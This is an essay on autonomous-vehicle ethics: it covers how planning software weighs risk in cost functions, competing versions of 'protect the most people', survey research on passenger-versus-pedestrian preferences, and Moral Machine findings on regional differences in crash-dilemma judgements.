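# Driverless cars and regional ethics: protecting the most people or following local moral norms

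## How a driverless car makes choices that affect people's safety

A driverless car is a road vehicle that can make a journey with no human at the controls. Its automated driving system, the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while active, steers, brakes and accelerates. How it does so determines how much danger the car creates and for whom. Human drivers make the same choices mostly by habit, each somewhat differently. Developers make many of an automated system's choices in advance, and every car that runs the software applies them.

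People in different countries disagree about how a driverless car should make choices that affect people's safety. A company that operates in many countries could give its cars the same objective everywhere, such as protecting as many people as possible, or it could adapt their behaviour to local moral beliefs. Either way, the company would have to build its decision into the software that chooses the car's manoeuvres.

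### From sensors to a chosen path

Companies publish little about the planning software in their commercial cars, and the clearest descriptions come from academic research. Designs vary, and some combine several planning steps in one neural network, but the steps are fairly standard.

A driverless car first detects what is around it. Its cameras, radar and laser scanners take readings many times a second. Software finds the objects in these readings, labels each one, for example as a car, cyclist or pedestrian, and estimates its position and speed.

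The system then has to predict where other road users will go, and it can only estimate probabilities. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes an open-source planner that makes these predictions with a neural network. For each road user, the network predicts a most likely path and a bell-shaped spread of less likely positions around it. The planner compares that spread with the car's own intended position to calculate the probability of a collision.

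Next the planner generates candidate paths. *Optimizing Passenger Comfort in Cost Functions for Trajectory Planning* (2018) describes three levels of planning: the route to the destination, the manoeuvre (such as changing lanes), and the trajectory, which is the exact line and speed the car will follow. The planner can keep the same route and manoeuvre for a while, but it must generate new candidate trajectories in every cycle of sensing, planning and moving.

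The car chooses among candidate paths using a cost function, a formula that gives each path a score, where lower is better. In *DSDNet* (2020), a driving system built from neural networks, the score accounts for all the futures the system has predicted, weighted by their likelihood. The risk of hitting a pedestrian who might step off the kerb therefore raises a path's score, but by less than a certain collision would. The car follows the path with the lowest score for one time step, then repeats the whole cycle.

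*Uncertainty-Aware Prediction and Application in Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2024) gives a typical cost function, which in simplified notation is:

$$\text{cost} = w_1 R + w_2 B + w_3 V + w_4 D$$

$R$ is the risk from other road users, $B$ the expected harm from hitting the edge of the road, $V$ the departure from the intended speed, and $D$ the departure from the planned route. The four $w$ terms are weights that the researchers set by hand. Sensors and predictions can supply $R$, $B$, $V$ and $D$ but not the weights, because no measurement can determine how many seconds of delay are worth a given rise in the chance of injuring a cyclist.

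In an example with invented numbers, a car comes up behind a cyclist. Staying behind carries 1 unit of risk and adds 10 seconds, while overtaking carries 4 units of risk and adds no delay. The car scores each option by multiplying the risk by a weight and adding the delay in seconds, then picks the option with the lower score. With a weight of 2, staying behind scores 12 and overtaking scores 8, so the car overtakes. With a weight of 5, the scores are 15 and 20, so the car stays behind. The situation and the car's predictions are the same in both cases, and the car acts differently only because the developer gave safety more weight relative to delay.

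This is also why it's hard to separate the moral weights from the merely technical ones. Even a seemingly technical weight, such as the one for keeping to the intended speed, affects safety because it's part of the same sum as the weight for risk. Raising it makes the car accept more risk to people in order to arrive on time.

Defining risk also involves ethical judgements. Geisslinger and colleagues define it as the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, on a scale from 0 to 1. They use American crash records to estimate harm from the masses and speeds of the two parties, the angle between them and the area of impact. They deliberately leave out age and gender, and they decline to rank death against a lifelong disabling injury. A reader looking only at the weights would miss these decisions. Their planner also sets a maximum acceptable risk, and the car may take a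 path above that limit only when no better class of path exists. In *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026), a language model adjusts the cost function to suit the situation or the user's request, but it cannot change a very high penalty that applies once the probability of a collision passes a set threshold.

Some systems learn part of the scoring from data instead. *DSDNet* uses a neural network to score how good a path is, so engineers don't set a number for every trade-off. People still make judgements about those trade-offs when they choose the training examples and decide what counts as success in training, but outsiders will have more trouble finding them there.

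### Three kinds of choice

The same machinery handles situations that raise rather different moral questions.

The choice that gets the most attention is the crash dilemma, in which every option will probably harm someone, and the options harm different people. Suppose a motorcyclist falls on a narrow bridge just ahead of the car, and the car cannot stop in time. If it stays in its lane, it hits the motorcyclist, and if it swerves, it hits an oncoming car with two people inside.

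Far more often, the car divides small risks among people who will almost certainly all be unhurt. Overtaking a cyclist is the standard example. Passing close puts the risk on the cyclist, passing wide moves some of it onto oncoming traffic and the car's own passengers, and staying behind delays everyone in the car. In Geisslinger and colleagues' version, overtaking exceeds the maximum acceptable risk, so their planner keeps the car behind the bicycle. Planners can make the division explicit. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026), for example, calculates the risk to the car and the risk to those around it separately, and balances both against efficient travel.

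A driverless car's choices about which rules and customs to follow also affect safety. For example, the law may require drivers to yield at a marked crossing where local drivers seldom do. Not yielding is a local convention that helps drivers coordinate, and it may or may not express a moral belief. A car that stops obeys the law and protects the pedestrian, though a driver behind who expects it to keep going may hit it. Obeying the law also means applying a moral judgement that a legislature has already made. Geisslinger and colleagues point out that speed limits and minimum distances reflect a view of how much danger is acceptable in exchange for keeping traffic moving.

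The crash dilemma takes its format from moral philosophy. In 1967 the philosopher Philippa Foot described the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from a track with five workers on it to a track with one. Judith Jarvis Thomson later named this the trolley problem, and philosophers have used its variants to ask why killing one person to save five seems right in some cases and wrong in others. Researchers then replaced the tram with a driverless car, most famously in the Moral Machine, an online experiment opened in 2016 that asked people worldwide whom the car should spare. A real car's planning software can never predict who will die with the certainty that the tram driver has.

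### One objective, many places

The concern is that a few developers write the objective that governs how cars treat millions of people. Those people had no say in it and hold different views about fair treatment on the road.

Commercial pressure makes this worse. Passengers have a personal reason to prefer a car that puts their own safety first, and Geisslinger and colleagues warn that this gives manufacturers an incentive to shift risk onto pedestrians and cyclists, who are not the customers. Some uniformity is desirable, since nobody wants brakes that work better in one country than in another. But a cost function contains things that people dispute as well as things they agree on. Geisslinger and colleagues allow for their planner to be adjusted to different cultures, but do not settle how far such adjustments would be admissible.

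Until recently all this was mostly hypothetical, but robotaxis (driverless cars that carry paying passengers) now run on several continents. DIGITIMES's *美中Robotaxi市場邁入爆發成長 2026年產值成長100% 合計估達8.5億美元*, a Taiwanese market study from October 2026, put the fleets at nearly 6,000 vehicles in 14 American cities and more than 6,700 in six Chinese ones. City counts vary with what they include, and Timbro's *Vem är det som kör, egentligen?*, a Swedish think-tank report from September 2026, gives about twenty Chinese cities with driverless traffic. It also names Zagreb as the first European city with its own robotaxi service.

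The largest American operator is Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet. It runs in 15 US cities, with 15 more next in line, and is expanding to London and Tokyo (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). In September 2026 it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California, a monthly record, according to state regulator data cited in Hubbard (2026), *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. A month later it was adding nearly 250 square miles to its service areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

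Companies that operate across borders matter more to the question of regional ethics than the totals. Pony.ai, a Chinese operator, had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September 2026. It runs them in Guangzhou and other Chinese cities, began driverless tests with passengers in Croatia that month, and is expanding towards London and Manchester, according to DoNews' *小马智行Q3 Robotaxi收入同比增165.4%，加速扩大海内外城市覆盖与车队规模*. Dubai has drawn several Chinese firms, though the numbers there are still small. 凤凰网's *中国无人出租车的迪拜热战* (2026) reports 144 robotaxis in the city in August, 48 of them in active service.

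These firms adapt their cars to the places they enter. An executive of Baidu, which runs the Apollo Go service in Dubai, said in *Letter from Mideast* (Xia, 2026) that Chinese companies had been optimising their systems for the climate, roads and regulations of the United Arab Emirates. That list doesn't include local views on how road users should share risk.

### How often crash dilemmas occur

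People who build driverless cars often reply that the ethical debate concerns situations that almost never happen. David Twohig, who used to work for Waymo, calls the trolley problem a myth in Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (2026). He argues that, in theory, a driverless car could not end up in a situation where it cannot prevent an accident. Many automotive engineers make a milder claim, that a car can almost always brake in time if it keeps to a safe speed, leaves enough distance and cannot be distracted by a phone. They conclude that developers should work on avoiding dilemmas rather than solving them.

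The milder version is sensible, but Twohig's is too strong. At 50 kilometres an hour on a dry road, a car needs about 12 metres to stop even if the brakes engage instantly. If someone falls into the road 8 metres ahead, the car can't stop in time, however well the software drives. A planner could rule out every such case only by refusing all risk, and Geisslinger and colleagues note that the vehicle would then not move at all.

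Driving records also support this. Waymo estimates that over 270 million driverless miles up to the end of June 2026, its cars had 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%. These figures imply that about 185 such crashes still happened, regardless of who was at fault.

The engineers have a point, however, because an unavoidable crash is a dilemma only if the car has another option that would hurt somebody else. A car hit from behind at a red light has no options. If one in a hundred of those 185 crashes had involved a real choice between people, there would have been about two such cases in 270 million miles. The true share may be lower.

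But even rare dilemmas add up as fleets grow. Americans drive roughly three trillion miles a year, so if dilemmas came up only once in a billion miles, full automation would still produce about 3,000 of them annually in the United States. The software will do something in each of them, whether or not anyone planned for it. When no path meets the normal requirements, the Munich planner switches to a cost function that ignores comfort and travel time and ranks the remaining paths by risk alone. A company that instead programs its cars to brake hard and stay in lane has also adopted a rule, under which the harm falls on whoever is in the lane.

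In *Empirical Essays in Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, Martins Martinho Bessa (2022) compared company reports with the scientific literature. The companies did not discuss trolley-type cases in their reports, but they alluded to extreme situations in ways that suggested underlying worry. Companies and researchers both accepted that driverless cars will not eliminate accidents.

The more important reply is that even a car that never faced a dilemma would divide risk in every planning cycle, such as when it passed a bicycle or chose a speed beside a row of parked vans. An expert group of the European Commission, whose recommendations Geisslinger and colleagues set out to implement, treats dilemmas as a limit case of this ordinary risk management, where the same weighing applies but the probabilities of harm are close to certainty. A weighting that gave cyclists slightly too little room might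 never stand out in any single crash report, but it would show up in the injury figures after millions of passes.

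## What it means to maximise the number of people protected

A developer could write "protect as many people as possible" into a cost function in at least four ways. These versions often give the same best path, but when they don't, choosing between them is a moral decision.

### Four versions of the objective

Suppose a car is comparing several paths. For each path $a$, its predictions give every person $i$ nearby, passengers included, a probability $p_i(a)$ of dying. The crudest version of the objective counts the people in danger and picks the path with the lowest count:

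$$N(a) = \text{number of people for whom } p_i(a) > t$$

The formula needs the threshold $t$ because everyone near a moving car faces some risk. The developer has to choose $t$, and the count can be very different at 1% than at 0.001%.

The usual version minimises expected deaths, the sum of everyone's probability of dying:

$$D(a) = \sum_i p_i(a)$$

On this measure, two people who each face a 50% risk count the same as one person who faces certain death. A developer who cares about how much life people lose could instead multiply each person's risk by $L_i$, the number of years that person would otherwise still live, and minimise expected life-years lost:

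$$Y(a) = \sum_i p_i(a)\,L_i$$

The last version looks beyond the single crash and maximises the lives that the whole fleet saves over time:

$$S = \sum_k m_k\,(h_k - c_k)$$

Here $m_k$ is the distance driverless cars cover in year $k$ in place of human drivers, $h_k$ is deaths per mile when humans drive, and $c_k$ is deaths per mile when the software drives. Better software lowers $c_k$. But how the cars behave may also change how many people are willing to use them, and so change $m_k$.

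An invented example shows how much these can differ. A car can take only two paths. Path A exposes one 80-year-old, who has 8 years left to live, to a 90% risk of death. Path B exposes each of four 30-year-olds, who have 50 years left, to a 20% risk.

| Measure | Path A | Path B | Better path |
|---|---|---|---|
| People endangered | 1 | 4 | A |
| Expected deaths | 0.9 | 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 | B |
| Expected life-years lost | 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 | 4 × 0.2 × 50 = 40 | A |
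| Highest risk to any one person | 90% | 20% | B |

The table has no row for the fleet version because nobody can calculate its result from one crash. The result would depend on how the public reacted to cars that routinely made this choice.

The result for expected deaths is also sensitive to small errors. If the car has underestimated the risk to each of the four people by three percentage points, the total for path B rises to 0.92 and path A has the lower total. The result for life-years is much less sensitive, since the risk to each person on path B would have to fall below 3.6% to change it. But to use life-years, the car has to know or estimate people's ages, and German guidelines forbid discriminating by age, as Gill (2021) notes in *Ethical dilemmas are really important to potential adopters of autonomous vehicles*.

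All four formulas leave out injuries. A path that breaks ten people's legs but kills nobody gets the best possible score on expected deaths, which is zero. A developer can fix this by putting deaths and injuries on one scale of harm, as Geisslinger and colleagues do, but then has to decide how many broken legs are as bad as a death.

The three versions that apply to a single manoeuvre also provide no reason for the car to set off, because a parked car endangers almost nobody. Motion-planning software avoids this problem by weighing risk against progress along the route. Only the fleet version counts the people who die because a human was driving instead of a driverless car.

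Most of the debate about maximising concerns expected deaths, so "maximising" has that meaning below unless the text says otherwise.

### Why maximise?

The simplest argument for protecting the most people is that every life should count equally. If a car can spare either five people or one, and nothing else distinguishes them, a rule that spares the one seems to treat that person's life as worth more than the five lives combined.

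The philosopher John Taurek rejected this in 1977. He argued that no one suffers five deaths, because each person loses only their own life. Tossing a coin would therefore be fairer, since it gives all six people the same 50% chance of being saved. Few people agree. *The Intensive Care Lifeboat*, a survey about rationing intensive care for newborns, also asked members of the public whether to send a lifeboat to five people or to one, and the overwhelming majority chose the five. In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017) put participants in a virtual-reality car and found that they generally spared as many people as they could. The popularity of saving more people doesn't refute Taurek, but anyone who wants cars to toss coins needs a strong argument for it.

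A more ambitious argument asks what people would choose before they knew their own place in the crash. The philosopher John Rawls called this choosing behind a "veil of ignorance". People who don't know which position they will occupy can't tilt the rules in their own favour, so whatever they choose has some claim to be fair. If $n$ people are involved and someone has an equal chance of being any of them, that person's own risk of death is:

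$$P(\text{I die}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i(a) = \frac{D(a)}{n}$$

The path with the fewest expected deaths therefore also gives a purely selfish chooser the best odds of surviving. In the example above, that chooser's risk of dying is 18% on path A and 16% on path B.

This result depends on the chooser caring only about survival. Someone who cares about years of life would expect to lose 1.44 years on path A and 8 years on path B, and would pick A. So veil-of-ignorance reasoning can support minimising the life-years lost just as well as minimising deaths. Huang, Bernhard and colleagues (2021), in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias*, tested a related case, in which a hospital's last ventilator could go to a 65-year-old or to a 25-year-old who arrived moments later. In the larger of their two studies, 77% of people who imagined an equal chance of being either patient wanted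 the younger one to have it. One patient dies whichever way the doctor decides, so this shows only that people use life-years when the number of deaths is equal, not what they would do when the two conflict, as in the example.

Rawls himself didn't draw the maximising conclusion. *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance* (Bruno, Spoto and colleagues, 2023) contrasts his version with that of the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi gave the choosers equal odds of being anyone, which leads to the formula above. Rawls gave them no odds and thought they should make the worst position as good as possible. Applied to risk of death, Rawls's rule also favours path B, but it can give very bad results in other cases. For example, it favours exposing ten people to a 20% risk each over exposing one person to a 30% risk, which means 2 expected deaths instead of 0.3.

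Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, tested whether thinking behind the veil changes what people approve of. Their 735 participants considered a car that could kill either its one passenger or nine pedestrians. Some first imagined having a 1 in 10 chance of being the passenger and a 9 in 10 chance of being a pedestrian. A control group did the same exercise with the odds reversed, which used the same numbers without making the reasoning impartial. The first group was afterwards more willing than the control group to approve of a car that minimises deaths.

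Critics have objected that the researchers told people to answer selfishly and then made the maximising option the safer choice. They did, but that is how Harsanyi's argument is supposed to work. A stronger objection is that people on actual roads don't have equal odds of being in any given position. *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* argues that a safety policy is in a person's interest if it lowers their risk at the time of the decision, even if they are later unlucky, just as it is prudent to take the safer form of transport even if it happens to crash. Nearly everyone could accept much safer cars on those grounds, but a rule for crash dilemmas is harder to defend that way. Someone who always rides a motorcycle alone will usually be in the smaller group, while a family of five in a car will usually be in the larger one. If the rider would be safer under some other rule,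 then maximising isn't in the rider's interest even before a crash.

### Claims that a body count leaves out

A passenger might object that the company owes its customers more than it owes strangers, since they have entrusted their lives to it and paid for the ride. Huang (2019), in *Law's Halo and the Moral Machine*, treats this as a conflict between a duty to save more lives and a duty to protect the passenger, whereas in the trolley problem the duty to save more lives conflicts with a prohibition on harming a bystander. In Huang's study, people's moral judgement of sacrificing the passenger shifted with what they heard about the law, and they were more inclined to think it morally prohibited when told that the law made the car put its own passengers first. This suggests that these intuitions are fairly easy to change, which makes it risky to treat them as an independent check on what the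 law should be.

The duty to passengers is real, but it seems a weak reason to let more people die. A taxi driver also has a duty to passengers, yet few people would think it permits driving onto a crowded pavement to save one of them. Pedestrians have no part in the agreement that creates this duty. Passengers can, however, reasonably demand to know which rule the car follows before they get in.

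Pedestrians have a different complaint, which is that people who choose to travel in a heavy, fast machine create a danger that people on foot do not, and this difference is not counted when probabilities are added up. The ethics commission of the German transport ministry took this view. Its guidelines, as Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021) report in *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, prohibit a car from sacrificing people who did not create the risk to save those who did.

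Mayer and colleagues tested how far the public accepts protecting the most people. In four experiments, they asked 1,390 people in Germany to judge crashes as a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. When the choice was between one passenger and one pedestrian, maximising favoured neither, and most people sacrificed the passenger. The exception was one experiment in which those who imagined being the passenger did not. As the number of passengers rose to two, five and then ten, opinion moved towards sacrificing the pedestrian. In one experiment, even the people who imagined being the pedestrian came to prefer this.

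So most participants seem to have treated responsibility for the risk as one consideration that large enough numbers can outweigh, whereas the German commission made it a hard constraint. A planner could follow the participants by giving each person a weight $r_i$:

$$D_r(a) = \sum_i r_i\,p_i(a)$$

If people outside the car had a weight of 3 and passengers a weight of 1, the car would spare one pedestrian over two passengers, but four passengers over one pedestrian. As with the other weights in a cost function, someone has to choose the 3, and there is no obvious basis for that choice.

 

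The principle behind such a weight also applies to pedestrians. Someone who runs into the road against a red light has created a risk too, and would presumably deserve a lower weight than someone on the pavement. But a car can't reliably tell a reckless pedestrian from a child chasing a ball.

People who take precautions perhaps have the strongest complaint against minimising expected deaths. Suppose a car must hit one of two motorcyclists, and the one wearing a helmet would have a 30% chance of dying, while the one without would have a 50% chance. A car that minimises expected deaths would hit the rider with the helmet because that rider was careful. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) raises a similar question about a car that swerves into a wall to avoid a motorcycle because its passenger is more likely to survive than the motorcyclist.

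If the car chose between the two riders at random, the helmet would cut its wearer's risk of death in this crash from 25% to 15%. Under the maximising rule, the helmeted rider's risk is 30% and the other rider's is zero. Such crashes are so rare, and helmets so useful in all the others, that no sensible rider would take one off because of this rule. The objection is therefore mainly about fairness. A developer can meet it with little added risk by using the same estimate of harm for every motorcyclist, whatever the rider is wearing. In this example, the car would then choose at random, which adds 0.1 expected deaths compared with always hitting the helmeted rider.

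### Approving of a car and buying it

Even people who accept maximising as a moral rule may not want to ride in a car that follows it. Bonnefon and colleagues found this in six online surveys that they ran between June and November 2015 and published in *Science* in 2016. They recruited 1,928 US residents through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and paid each 25 cents.

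In the first survey (182 people), 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. On a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties), the median answer for how to program cars was 85. The second survey (451 people) varied the number of pedestrians. Only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian, and approval rose with the number saved.

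A gap between moral approval and willingness to buy appeared in the third survey (259 people), which asked participants to imagine a family member in the car with them. They still rated sacrificing the passengers as moral on average, but their median likelihood of buying a car that would do so was 19 out of 100, against 50 for a car that protected its passengers. In the fourth survey (267 people), participants divided 100 points among different algorithms. The algorithm that killed its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but only 33 for a car they would buy themselves.

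Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma. Everyone would be safer if all cars minimised deaths, yet each person does better in a car that puts its passengers first. Letting owners choose the setting would encourage them to protect themselves. Governments usually solve such problems by making the cooperative choice compulsory, so the last two surveys asked about regulation. In the fifth survey (376 people), support for legally enforcing the sacrifice of passengers stayed below the midpoint of the scale in every scenario. In the sixth (393 people), the median likelihood of buying a driverless car fell from 59 without regulation to 21 with it.

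The participants were not a representative sample, they were imagining their own certain death, and they were not deciding whether to buy a real car. The researchers warned that they had measured public opinion when the issue was still very new.

Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2017), in a commentary on *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles*, argued that its scenarios put people inside the car and never reminded them that car buyers are pedestrians too. A later experiment, which Martin, Kusev and van Schaik describe in *Autonomous Vehicles*, tested this on 300 people. Some read that they were the sole passenger, while others read that they could be either the passenger or one of the ten pedestrians. Everyone then divided £50,000 between a car that would swerve and one that would stay on course. Among those who read that they could be either, the gap between what people approved of and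 what they would buy disappeared.

That is good evidence that the gap depends on which role people have in mind, but weaker evidence about what they would buy, because someone choosing a car imagines riding in it. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, which combines seven studies and more than ten thousand decisions, also found that people protect whoever they are asked to imagine being. But in one of Mayer and colleagues' experiments, a majority of those imagining themselves as the passenger would still sacrifice the passenger to save two or more pedestrians. A further experiment, which used a questioning method that hides individual answers, found no sign that people had been exaggerating their altruism.

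The gap also looks smaller in China. Sui (2023), in *Exploring moral algorithm preferences in autonomous vehicle dilemmas*, surveyed 460 people there. About 56% would design a car that sacrifices the few to save the many, and 44% would buy one, similar to the 42% who would buy a car that always protects its owner. The most popular option was a hybrid, which 77% would buy. It protects its owner over pedestrians, and saves the larger group when only pedestrians are at risk.

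The hybrid's popularity is odd because it does exactly what the unpopular selfish car does whenever the owner's life is at stake. Sui described the selfish car as directly sacrificing pedestrians and always presented the hybrid last, and either choice could have affected the answers. The survey is therefore weaker evidence of which rule people want than of how much the description matters.

### Why a maximiser might follow local opinion

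If the way a car behaves affects how many people use it, then minimising deaths in each crash may not minimise deaths overall. Suppose that 1,000 people a year die on a region's roads when humans do all the driving. A company offers a car that causes 90% fewer deaths than a human-driven one, but local people dislike how it treats road users, and it replaces only 30% of driving. Adjusting it to local opinion makes it slightly less safe, at 89% fewer deaths, but raises its share to 40%. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that deaths are spread evenly over all driving:

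$$1000 \times 0.30 \times 0.90 = 270 \text{ deaths prevented}$$

$$1000 \times 0.40 \times 0.89 = 356 \text{ deaths prevented}$$

The less safe car prevents 86 more deaths. It would prevent more deaths than the original at any share above about 30.4%, so even a tiny increase in adoption would justify giving up one percentage point of safety. But if the local version cut deaths by only 60%, it would prevent 240 deaths at a 40% share, and the company should keep the original.

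Bonnefon and colleagues make the same kind of argument about regulation. They warn that a law requiring cars to minimise casualties could cause more deaths by delaying adoption than it prevented. *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* reports that, in the Moral Machine results, the preference for saving the most lives was much stronger in Western countries than in Eastern ones, so the argument can also support different settings in different places.

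But this respects local opinion only in a limited way. A fleet-level maximiser would treat moral beliefs as facts about demand, and ignore any that didn't affect adoption. It would also give most weight to the people whose decisions affect adoption. If buyers insisted on cars that put passengers first, the maximiser might have to supply them, which would put pedestrians at greater risk.

The whole argument depends on the adoption effect, and the evidence for that is weak. Gill asked 1,006 US adults to divide 100 points among ten challenges facing driverless cars, based on how important it was to overcome each before they would adopt such a car. The choice between harming a passenger and harming a pedestrian came first, with 13.8 points, ahead of bad weather and liability. It was also the only challenge whose importance helped to predict how willing people were to buy, and those who gave it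 more points were less willing. However, its lead was modest, since an even split would have given each challenge 10 points. Causation could also run the other way, because people who already distrust driverless cars may worry more about being sacrificed by one.

Public perception can also matter in other ways. *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (Slotkin, 2026) describes a power cut in San Francisco that left some Waymo cars stranded at dark traffic lights. None crashed and nobody was hurt, but a city supervisor called for a hearing. Slotkin argues that such reactions slow the adoption of cars that would save lives. However, this example concerns trust in the technology and is little evidence of whether people care which rule a car follows in a dilemma.

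Current behaviour suggests, if anything, that the rule would have a small effect on whether people use driverless cars. Robotaxis already attract many passengers, although companies publish little about how their software would choose between people in a crash. Hailing a ride is also a smaller commitment than buying a car, which is what the surveys asked about. But passenger counts leave out everyone who stayed away, and a single notorious crash could make the rule much more visible.

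To establish the effect, researchers would need to observe real rides or purchases by people who knew how the car was programmed to treat them and others. A company could introduce different settings in similar cities, publicise them, and compare uptake while keeping prices and waiting times the same. The comparison would have to run long enough for the novelty to wear off, and measure each setting's effect on injuries and deaths as well as demand. It would also need to record how the new passengers used to travel, because switching from driving to a robotaxi adds to the lives saved, while switching from the train may not.

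## How judgements about unavoidable crashes differ between countries

People around the world largely agree about which groups a driverless car should spare when it can't avoid hitting someone, but they disagree more about how much each reason for sparing people should count. Most of the evidence comes from the Moral Machine. Its results are easy to misread because a country can rank last for a preference that its people still clearly have.

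### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine was a viral online game open to anyone. In *The Moral Machine Experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues analysed 39.61 million decisions by about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. The team included Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, who had run the earlier American surveys.

Each dilemma showed two pictures of a driverless car whose brakes had failed, one in which it stayed on course and one in which it swerved. Both pictures showed who would die, and participants clicked on the outcome they preferred. Each group at risk had one to five characters, drawn from 20 that included children, elderly people, doctors, executives, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. Every character was certain to die or survive. The researchers admitted that this certainty was technologically unrealistic, but they needed it to keep the project manageable.

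Each session had 13 dilemmas. Twelve tested six attributes (species, number, age, sex, fitness and social status), with two dilemmas for each. The software matched the two groups as closely as it could on everything else. In an age dilemma, the groups were the same size, and a boy in one group was paired with a man or an elderly man in the other. In a number dilemma, the larger group contained the same characters as the smaller one, plus up to four more. The remaining dilemma was completely random.

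In all twelve matched dilemmas, the software also varied which group the car would spare by staying on course, whether people were passengers or pedestrians, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. This made nine attributes in total and about 26 million possible dilemmas.

### How to read an AMCE

To separate the influence of nine attributes that all varied at once, the researchers calculated an average marginal component effect (AMCE) for each one. An AMCE is the change in the probability that participants spare a group when one of its attributes changes, averaged over all the other attributes. For age, it is:

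$$\text{AMCE}_{\text{age}} = \sum_r P(r)\,\big[P(\text{spare} \mid \text{young}, r) - P(\text{spare} \mid \text{old}, r)\big]$$

Here $r$ is a combination of the other attributes and $P(r)$ is how often it occurs. A simple example with invented numbers has only two attributes, and shows how often participants spare each group:

| Group | Car spares it by staying on course | Car spares it by swerving |
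|---|---|---|
| Younger | 80% | 70% |
| Older | 30% | 20% |

Participants spare the younger group 75% of the time on average and the older group 25% of the time, so the AMCE for youth is 0.50. In the same four numbers, participants spare a group 55% of the time when the car can do so by staying on course and 45% when it has to swerve, so the AMCE for inaction is 0.10.

The method works because the software assigned the attributes at random, so younger groups, for instance, were no more likely than older ones to be crossing legally. Passengers can't cross a road illegally, however, so Awad and colleagues compared passengers with pedestrians only in dilemmas without crossing signals.

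When every dilemma pits one kind of group against its opposite, as with age and number, an AMCE also converts easily into a percentage:

$$P(\text{spare the favoured group}) = \frac{1 + \text{AMCE}}{2}$$

An AMCE of zero therefore means an even split, and a negative one means that people on balance prefer the other group.

An AMCE is an average over people as well as over dilemmas. A value of 0.50 could mean that every participant chooses the young three times out of four, or that three-quarters of participants always choose the young and the rest always choose the old. So when researchers call a country's preference "weak", the AMCE alone cannot show whether that reflects mild opinions or a large dissenting minority.

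### What people agreed on

Worldwide, participants' three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more characters over fewer, and the young over the old. The average marginal component effect (AMCE) for youth was 0.49, so participants spared the younger group in about 74.5% of age dilemmas. The next two preferences, for sparing people who were crossing legally and people of higher social status, were about equally strong. The analysis of social status compared executives with homeless people.

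Participants also showed weaker preferences for sparing fit people over large ones, women over men and pedestrians over passengers, and a slight preference for the car to stay on course. In Awad and colleagues' plots for individual countries, the preference for women ranges from about 0 to 0.3, and the preference for higher status from about 0.2 to 0.5.

When the researchers compared individual characters, participants were most likely to spare a baby in a pushchair, then a girl, a boy and a pregnant woman. Participants spared criminals less often than dogs. Nobody proposes to build that result into a car. The experiment recorded people's preferences but didn't ask for their reasons.

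Personal background made little difference to participants' judgements. Nearly 493,000 participants filled in a survey about their age, sex, education, income, politics and religion. None of these changed any of the nine effects by as much as 0.1, and none split people into groups with opposite preferences. For example, both men and women preferred to spare women, though the preference was stronger among women.

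### Three groups of countries

To compare countries, Awad and colleagues took the 130 that had at least 100 respondents and calculated nine AMCEs for each. They then standardised these values, so that each one showed how far a country was from the average relative to the usual spread between countries. This turned every country into a point in a nine-dimensional space, where nearby points represented countries with similar answers. An algorithm started with 130 separate points and repeatedly merged the groups whose combination added least to the variation within groups. The researchers settled on three clusters:

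- **Western:** North America and many European countries with Protestant, Catholic or Orthodox traditions.
- **Eastern:** East Asian countries such as Japan and Taiwan, and Islamic countries such as Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.
- **Southern:** Latin America, along with France, its overseas territories and some countries that France once ruled.

The labels are approximate, as the position of France suggests. Still, the algorithm had no information about geography or culture, yet its groups broadly match an established map of cultural values. Similar clusters appeared when the researchers used only participants who had not opened the written descriptions, so differences in translation probably don't explain the clusters.

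The preferences for sparing the young and people of higher status were both weakest in the Eastern cluster and strongest in the Southern one. Southern countries also had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets and unusually strong preferences for sparing women and fit people. The three clusters closely matched each other on just two attributes. All of them moderately favoured people who were crossing legally, and weakly favoured pedestrians over the car's passengers.

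Standardising makes these contrasts look larger than they are, because it gives an attribute on which countries barely differ the same influence as one on which they differ a lot. Krügel (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, also says that the clusters differ mainly in the strength of some preferences.

Countries in the same cluster also differ from each other, yet a company that used the clusters to choose three regional settings would treat Japan and Pakistan alike. The clusters have about the same average preference for sparing people who cross legally, but individual countries vary considerably.

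### What the differences go along with

Awad and colleagues checked whether the answers people gave in each country were related to its economy, institutions and culture. They used Spearman correlations, which compare how countries rank on two measures. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they have no consistent relationship.

| Country-level measure | Moral Machine result | Correlation | Countries |
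|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | Stronger preference for sparing more people | 0.50 | 87 |
| Individualism | Stronger preference for sparing the young | 0.43 | 87 |
| Rule of law | Stronger preference for people crossing legally | 0.30 | 122 |
| GDP per person | Stronger preference for people crossing legally | 0.34 | 110 |
| Economic inequality | Stronger preference for higher status | 0.41 | 98 |
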